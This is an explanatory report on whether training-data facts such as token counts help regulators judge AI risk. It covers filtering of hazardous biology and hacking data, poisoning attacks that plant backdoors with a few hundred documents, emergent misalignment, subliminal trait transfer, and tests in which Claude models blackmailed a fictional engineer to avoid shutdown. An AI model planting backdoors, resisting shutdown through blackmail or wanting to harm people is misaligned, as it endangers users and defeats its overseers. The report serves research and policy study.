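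Developers of leading biological models already exclude hazardous data. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this substantially weakened its predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins and did little damage elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) note in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the Evo models were poor at predicting mutation effects in those viruses when released. Further training can restore some of the abilities that filtering removes, and both research groups conclude that an open biological model needs other safeguards as well.

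### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments so far used small or specialised models. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places it in the class of models with about 3 trillion parameters. The model is based on an earlier one, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in having had much more post-training.

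During that post-training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material mixed into the general data of a middle stage of training and to some reinforcement learning tasks about security. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

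Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

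The new training raised the score by 57 points when the security data was included. Removing that data reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The version prepared for release still scores far higher than its predecessor.

The percentages may make the removal look less effective than it was. On Moonshot's own test, the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The gap could be wider on harder tasks, because a test on which a model solves nine tasks in ten has few that are hard enough to show a difference.

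The UK AI Security Institute and the American agency CAISI tested the older model, Kimi K3, on a longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. Nobody has published a comparable result for the filtered successor.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It argues that open models also help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The removal met the company's aim, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model and, by the company's account, below the best closed ones. But that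 aim is relative, so it permits a very capable hacking model as long as another one is already available.

The comparison with Kimi K3 best shows how little a token count indicates. The two models share their original pretraining, so a published pretraining count would hardly distinguish them, yet one solves a third of the exploit tasks and the other solves four fifths.

### Facts and skills

Filtering removed nearly all of what small models knew about medicine or dangerous biology, but only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The difference in model size may explain some of this gap, and Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training. The subject itself probably matters too.

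A model can learn a specific fact, such as which mutation appeared in a particular experiment, only from text that states it or lets the model infer it. If a filter removes that text, the model's general intelligence won't easily make up for the loss. Hacking is different because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A programmer who can follow how data moves through a program, notice an error and test a fix already has most of the skills needed to exploit the error. To keep a model from learning those skills, its developer would have to remove most of the code from the training data.

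The third premise is partly right for skills of this kind, because more general training can make a model more dangerous even when the developer has deleted the obviously dangerous text. But the total number of pretraining tokens is still a poor measure of general ability, as the two Kimi models show.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to act in certain ways. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained with it, and concluded that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is true of tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't depend on precise information. Scientific knowledge, however, comes from a small number of documents,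 so deleting them can work.

An experiment on fine-tuning data is consistent with that suggestion. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used several methods to estimate which of 25,000 documents contributed most to a model's behaviours, then removed the top 10 percent and retrained the model. For all behaviours except refusal, this worked no better than removing 10 percent at random. A behaviour may survive the removal of the documents that contribute most to it if many others each contribute a little.

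### Broad and narrow targets

The breadth of the filter also affects the result. Rathi and Radford removed nearly everything medical, and O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8 percent of their documents. Chen and colleagues filtered more narrowly and got a smaller effect. A broad filter also removes background knowledge that a model could use to work out some of the missing facts.

Maiwald and colleagues measured this trade-off by training models with filters of different breadth. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the entries, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives, 42 times as many entries, raised it by 0.161. The narrow filter therefore had almost two thirds of the effect of the broad one. The narrow filter's effect was mostly limited to the virus families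 it excluded.

That is encouraging for a developer who wants to block a few specific dangers and keep everything else. It also means a narrow filter protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. The extra effect of the broader filter grew with model size, so the best breadth for a small model may be too narrow for a large one.

The boundary around hazardous material is harder to draw in language than in proteins. Research on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues avoided deciding such cases by using an existing benchmark to define danger. Two developers could both truthfully say they had filtered out hazardous biology after deleting very different things.

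### Information supplied at the time of use

A model trained on no text about a subject can still use a document about it that someone provides. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each paired with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Models whose training data had been filtered to remove this material did poorly on the questions alone, but did well when given the summaries. This ability probably matters more now that many models can search the web.

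Someone who can find the right paper through a model's search tool could usually find it without the model, so the model adds less than it would if it had learned the answer in training. This argument is weaker for capable models, because they can also explain a difficult paper or combine several, and filtering removes stored knowledge without removing that ability.

Filtering works better when combined with other safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, the filtered models stopped answering the questions correctly even when given the summary. Rathi and Radford also recommend combining filtering with other protections. They point out that a model with gaps in its knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to detect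 the problem.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model's capabilities would then depend on who is using it, even though its parameters and token count stay the same.

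Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked that the filters worked. An outsider would need those details, and some proof that the developer had applied the filter, to know whether a corpus of 10 trillion tokens held a billion hazardous tokens or 50 million.

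## Small amounts of data that change a model's behaviour

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but doesn't settle how it behaves. A model may reliably refuse to help an attacker despite knowing a lot of virology, and filtering out that knowledge may not stop it from deceiving its users. Total token count is an even poorer indicator of the risk from a model's behaviour than of the risk from its knowledge, because a few hundred documents or a few thousand training examples can sometimes change how a model acts.

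### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting documents in a training set to change how the finished model behaves. Outsiders can attempt it because developers collect much of their text from the open web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training set, such as 0.1 percent. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion.

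Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data hardly matters. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half as many and twice as many tokens, to vary the amount of clean text without changing the model size. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

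The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase occurs in the input. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
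| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the largest run, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. A token count published to five digits would be the same with or without the poisoned documents. Safety filters would also have to be extremely thorough, since one that caught 95 percent of 5,000 poisoned documents would miss 250.

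The likely reason is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. Gu and colleagues' measurements with invented biographies are consistent with this. At the rate they found, a model 22 times as large can learn facts about 35 times as rare, while the largest model here had 22 times as much text as the smallest.

The model wrote gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise, a behaviour Anthropic calls "low-stakes". Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. In a second experiment, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

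Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, and later results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful planted behaviour can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, more strongly in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference between two named things. After instruction fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15 percent. The kind of behaviour may explain the difference, but nobody has tested both kinds in the same models.

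### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of computer code with security flaws. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the examples. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. They called the effect emergent misalignment. (Misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers and users intend.)

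The best-known misalignment rate, 20 percent, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that don't invite a harmful ending. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. They trained each model on 5,400 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that would be 5.4 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining.

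Any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety training, so the study counted only the difference between the versions trained on insecure code and on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one run.

Whether the same dataset produced misalignment also depended on when training stopped. Across the open models, seven runs produced misalignment. In five of them, an earlier copy of the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task without measurable misalignment. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93 percent of the task after about 1,000 examples and became misaligned only as training continued.

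Researchers disagree about which models are most at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found large differences between models but no clear link to size.

The measurements can also mislead. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences. A grading model classed 5.9 and 4.5 percent of their coherent answers as misaligned, while another group had reported 4.0 percent after training on misaligned code. The paper concludes that harmless data can cause the effect. The grader may also mark about one answer in twenty as misaligned whatever the training data, which would make low rates meaningless without a control. *An Emergent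 Mirage* (2026) reports that results can depend on superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

The effect is real in some large models but less general than the first reports suggested. A few examples may change a model so much because they strengthen a character it already learned to imitate in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger when four open models became misaligned. Strengthening one such pattern in a well-behaved model could make up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Persona Features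 Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a similar "toxic persona" pattern became more active when as little as 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could recognise insecure code as bad training data, but data that looks harmless can also change a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often picked up the trait, which in some experiments was misalignment. Subliminal learning is a side effect of distillation, which developers use routinely.

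van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher with a trait, and a control student trained on 10,000 lists from the same model without it. In one case, the teacher's trait was a love of Donald Trump. When the researchers asked the students to name a favourite politician, the control student named Trump 0.06 percent of the time and the other student 78 percent of the time.

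Other results were much weaker. One of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect with any trait. Some Qwen2.5-7B students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. A simple classifier trained to distinguish lists written by models with and without a trait did barely better than guessing, so someone inspecting the data would probably not notice anything wrong.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started training from different random parameters. Their mathematical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, imitating the teacher on any text moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction.

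Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point makes a student much more likely to pick up a teacher's preference, but that this can happen without one. They compared small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the models had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the student exceeded every control in only 19 percent of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model.

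In a variant where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90 percent as much transfer as training on 20,000.

It is unclear how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a small model's parameters, which is evidence against that explanation, at least for small models.

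### What pretraining text about AI does

Pretraining data contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model could learn from them how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

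The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it, as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned. They had generated training documents about similar situations for only some of the questions, so the rest tested whether the effect went beyond the situations in the documents.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
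|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 percent of the tokens, so the four token counts were almost the same. An even smaller amount worked when it was added at the end. The researchers took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, about 0.1 percent of the total, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout.

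After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time and the model with good examples 9 percent. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Perhaps post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. An auditor who found many documents about misaligned AI in a corpus could not safely conclude that they had made the finished model worse.

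The models were small, and two-option questions are a crude test of behaviour. The researchers also trained each version only once and left out reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has reported similar results for much more capable models. In earlier tests, Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of such documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller experiment, 14 million tokens of stories that weren't about blackmail reduced misalignment significantly. In a test with a smaller type of Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

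Another of their comparisons shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its effect. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it behaved badly in three kinds of test scenario.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its values | about 30 million | 3% |
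| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The smallest dataset matched one 28 times its size, even though it resembled the tests much less. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to better fit its principles, the rate rose from about 1 to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that Claude 4's safety training didn't cover situations in which the model acts on its own with software tools, so it fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Their evidence includes one scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. They say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they tested their own company's models in a limited set of scenarios.

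### How often this happens in ordinary training

Most of these effects come from experiments in which researchers planted the documents, chose the insecure code or told the teacher model to love owls. Researchers also tended to study the settings in which an effect appeared. Their experiments show that a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The earlier attempt to filter behaviours out of a fine-tuning dataset also suggests that many of them depend on a lot of data.

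Some of the evidence does come from ordinary data. When Tice and colleagues removed existing web text about AI from the corpus, misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 percentage points. However, their filter flagged about 9 percent of the corpus, which is not a tiny part.

Developers have also found unplanned cases in their own models. The Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, describes an early version that sometimes acted as if a fictional chicken company had helped to train it. The company came from an experiment on AI deception, and about 150,000 of its published transcripts had ended up in the pretraining data. Further training removed most of the odd behaviour. Anthropic looked for wider effects on the model's conduct and concluded that they were very unlikely.

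OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began in reinforcement learning. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. This personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses that did not use the personality, and OpenAI later found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

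Both cases were harmless, and people noticed them because the behaviour was so strange. A slight tendency to flatter users or hide mistakes would be much harder to notice and trace to its source. Nobody has published an estimate of how common such effects are in commercial models.

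## Which facts about a dataset would inform oversight

Repetition, filtering, rewriting and a few hundred planted documents can all change a model while its token count stays the same. A regulator could ask developers about each. But some facts about a dataset are hard to measure consistently, and publishing others would help the people the regulator is worried about, so the regulator has to choose carefully.

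### Four tests for a useful fact

A fact worth asking for should help predict risk even when the regulator already knows the model's size and training compute. Two competent teams who measure it on the same dataset should get about the same answer. A developer shouldn't be able to change the answer easily without changing the model. The developer should also be able to disclose it without guiding attackers to dangerous material or showing competitors how to build the model.

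Facts that would inform oversight can be unsafe to publish. A list of the hazardous papers that a filter missed would reveal a lot about the model, but nobody should publish it. The total token count is safe to publish largely because it reveals little about the model.

The table rates six facts. The ratings are judgements, and most of the experiments behind them used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The last column applies only to publication, since a developer could tell a regulator much more in confidence.

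| Fact | Adds to size and compute? | Consistent? | Hard to game? | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens seen | Almost nothing | Fairly, for English and code | No | Yes |
| Unique tokens and epochs | A little, or more if given by subject | Only with a shared rule for near-copies | No | Mostly |
| Share of each subject | Yes, combined with token totals | Only with shared categories | Partly | Broad shares only |
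| Hazardous tokens before and after filtering, with error rates | Yes, for specialist knowledge | Poorly | Partly | Totals yes, filter details no |
| Synthetic share and generator | Yes | Well for the developer's own text, poorly for web text | Partly | Mostly |
| Subjects of post-training tasks | Yes, strongly | No common unit | Partly | Subjects yes, tasks no |

### Totals, repeats and subjects

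Size and compute already determine the total number of tokens seen in pretraining. Rearranging the compute formula gives

D ≈ C / (6 × N)

A token count adds information only when it is inconsistent with the reported parameter count and training compute. Suppose a developer reports 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens accounts for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so 70 percent of the compute went to something else, such as reinforcement learning, and an official could ask what it was. Finding such gaps is probably the best use of a token count in oversight.

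The number of unique tokens adds information because model size and compute don't determine it, but developers can easily inflate it. Instead of training on the same 1 trillion tokens four times, a developer can have a model paraphrase the corpus three times and report 4 trillion unique tokens. A rule that catches only near-identical wording would miss the paraphrases.

Figures for each subject would be more useful than an average for the whole corpus, which hides heavy repetition of small parts. If one developer reports training a model on 20 billion unique tokens of virology three times, and another reports training on 5 billion once, an official can tell that the first model was trained on twelve times as many virology tokens, counting repeats.

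That comparison works only if both developers define virology the same way. A paper on how a coronavirus enters human cells could go under biology, medicine or academic writing, and each developer uses its own classifier to decide. Virology also covers much more than dangerous material. Half a percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 50 billion tokens, and knowing that they concern virology doesn't show whether they include the few documents that would help an attacker.

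Developers have commercial reasons to keep the exact shares secret. They spend heavily on finding a good mix, and a competitor could copy it for free. The European Commission accepted this argument and doesn't require "the exact mix and composition of data sources" in its training summaries.

### What counts as hazardous

An official judging a model's dangerous knowledge would most like to know how many hazardous tokens it trained on, because a filter can cut that number twentyfold and hardly change the total token count. A developer could report the number of hazardous tokens before and after filtering, along with the filter's recall and false-positive rate.

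The amount of hazardous data in a dataset depends on how the developer defines hazardous. In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, the broadest definition covered 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest, even though labels for proteins are far cleaner than any for text.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tried to separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones, to test whether language models refuse only the dangerous ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and the researchers included a prompt only if the reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. They sorted the prompts into three tiers.

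| Tier | Prompts | Example topics | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading the checks on DNA orders | Leave out of training data and refuse general users |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | General virus engineering, measuring the amount of a pathogen | Allow for verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Harmless biology, widely known facts about risky subjects | Always answer |

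Two honest developers could disagree most about the middle tier. Counting only the top tier as hazardous would give a tiny number, and adding the middle tier would include a good deal of routine virology. Marshall and colleagues describe the present boundary as a gradient.

Counting by organism would be more consistent, because governments publish lists of dangerous pathogens, and BioTIER has a tag for prompts about them. But some BioTIER prompts name no organism, because they concern methods that work for many organisms or because the writers hid the name on purpose. A developer who searched for names would miss such text and would count harmless articles on the history of smallpox.

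A corpus is also harder to sort than a set of prompts. The specialists could leave out any prompt they disagreed about, but a filter has to either keep or delete each document. A paper may contain twenty pages of ordinary methods and one paragraph that belongs in the top tier. The number of hazardous tokens then depends on whether the developer counts only that paragraph or the whole paper.

Even with an agreed definition, measuring what a filter missed is difficult. If one document in 200,000 is still hazardous after filtering, a random sample of 10,000 documents has a 95 percent chance of containing none. Reviewers can instead check documents that barely passed the filter, but they will then miss hazardous text that the filter scored as clearly safe.

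Testing the filter on invented examples is easier, but Chen and colleagues found that it can be badly misleading. A published error rate therefore means little without a description of the documents used to measure it.

The count is also better evidence about knowledge than about harm. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work, though there were signs that it helped with some steps. Newer models may help more.

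A developer could publish the totals and error rates at little risk. Publishing the filter's key terms and the list of deleted documents would be riskier, because together they would show an attacker what to read. A regulator could still agree with developers in private on a common definition of what to filter. This would make their numbers comparable and close some loopholes, since an attacker can put a question to several models and use whichever was filtered under the loosest definition.

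### Synthetic text and post-training tasks

The share of a dataset that is synthetic and the name of the model that generated it can reveal learning that the token count doesn't, such as coding skill picked up from the generator's text. An official who knew the generator's name could look up its abilities and, if its developer had published them, its training sources. The official could also tell whether the generator and the model trained on its text are closely related, which is when hidden traits pass between them most easily.

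A developer can count the text it generated itself, but it can't know how much of the web other people's models wrote. The definition of synthetic data could also let developers avoid disclosure. The Commission excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data" from the synthetic data that providers must describe, and gives the example of adding text descriptions to images. Correcting a page's spelling is clearly cleaning and turning it into questions and answers goes further, but a developer could try to describe many kinds of rewriting in between as cleaning.

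The subjects of post-training tasks may be the most informative of the six facts for current models, as the jump in hacking skill from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. A useful report would give the share of post-training compute used for each subject, since the number of tasks means little when one may take a hundred attempts and another only one.

The same example shows how a truthful report could mislead. After Moonshot removed the security tasks, its list of subjects would have included programming but not security, although most of the new hacking skill remained. An official reading the list would have to know which ordinary skills carry over to dangerous ones. Developers guard their tasks because competitors could train on them, but a list of subjects gives away much less than the tasks.

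None of the six facts would expose a backdoor made with a few hundred poisoned documents, because the developer doesn't know they are there.

### The case for a simple threshold

The more informative facts all take work to collect, and several need definitions that don't yet exist. A token total is easy to collect, and developers know it early because they choose a model's size and number of tokens before a large run so that they can reserve the hardware. They get test results only after spending much of the money. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold, even if training is still under way, but nobody could write a similar rule about how much virology a model will know.

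In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for a first screen because it correlates with capability and developers can measure it early. They think crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, such as capability tests and risk assessments, and that officials should choose safeguards based on the results rather than on compute alone. Epoch AI also calls training compute a useful proxy for capability.

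Little of this argument applies to token counts. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover Qwen3-1.7B, which took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but not a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 300 times as much. Compute is a better measure for a simple first screen.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the fixed thresholds that governments had chosen would probably fail. Better data, post-training and longer computation when answering all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Small new models were already outperforming much larger old ones. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined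 with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures, so the two positions are fairly close. They differ mainly on whether a compute threshold is a good enough first screen in the meantime. The answer depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold and how many harmless ones the regulator has the capacity to examine.

A growing number of models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 will do so by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it, however, lets more capable models fall below it.

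In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which put them below the threshold, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

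California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the year's Claude models would fall outside this definition, although Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained any model above that threshold. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation.

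Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guesses that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations. He also guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take 10²⁶, and models as capable as those a fixed threshold was meant to cover would soon fall below it. backslashN thinks this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough.

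This supports Hooker on the 10²⁶ threshold, but it is weaker evidence against screening by compute at all. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover many of these models, and Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold and making the first examination very light. Questions about data would fit well at that stage, when a developer has planned its dataset but may not have finished training.

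### Rules that look at content

The United States briefly had a reporting threshold that depended on the type of data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Biological models are usually much smaller than leading language models, so the higher threshold alone would have missed almost all of them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

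The lower threshold still applied equally to all biological sequences. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the compute formula, so the order would not have covered it whether or not its data included viruses. If they had used twenty times as much compute, the order would have covered the model with or without viral data, though only the version trained on viruses would have learned viral proteins well. The word "primarily" left another gap, because a language model with a tenth of its 10 trillion tokens from genomes would have trained on a trillion tokens of biological sequence but been subject only to the higher threshold.

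Some biosecurity researchers would rather control the data, and propose grading biological datasets by how much they could help a model learn dangerous traits, such as what lets a virus spread or escape immunity, much as laboratories grade pathogens. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the most sensitive. This control works before any filter does, because developers can't train on data they never receive. People have already copied today's public data, so the idea is more promising for new measurements.

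The table compares what developers of general models must disclose under the European Commission's template and under AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026.

| Fact | EU training summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three broad bands, or another unit | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Unique tokens and epochs | Not required | Not required |
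| Subject shares | Types of content, without shares | Types of data, without shares |
| Hazardous content and filtering | Measures against illegal content | Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose |
| Synthetic data | Whether used, and which models wrote it | Whether used |
| Post-training subjects | No breakdown by subject | No breakdown by subject |

The Commission's template divides data by origin into public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Providers name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type. For web pages they scraped themselves, they list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies.

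These details help a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its articles, but they are less useful for safety. A list of domains might include a site that hosts scientific papers, but it would not show an official which virology papers the developer kept. A small site with unusually dangerous material would probably not appear on the list.

The section on filtering has a similar limit because it covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material and child sexual abuse material. Most papers that help with dangerous biology are legal to publish, so a developer who deleted them all could give the same answer as one who kept them. But the template requires the names of any generators already on the EU market, with links to their own summaries where available, so an official could follow the links from one model to the next.

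California requires developers to describe any cleaning or processing of their data, whatever its purpose, so they would have to describe a filter for hazardous biology. But they need to give only a high-level summary and don't have to report how much the filter removed or how well it worked. The law's unit of size, the data point, is even vaguer than a token, because a book could be one data point or thousands, depending on how the developer stores it.

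### Why disclosures often fall short

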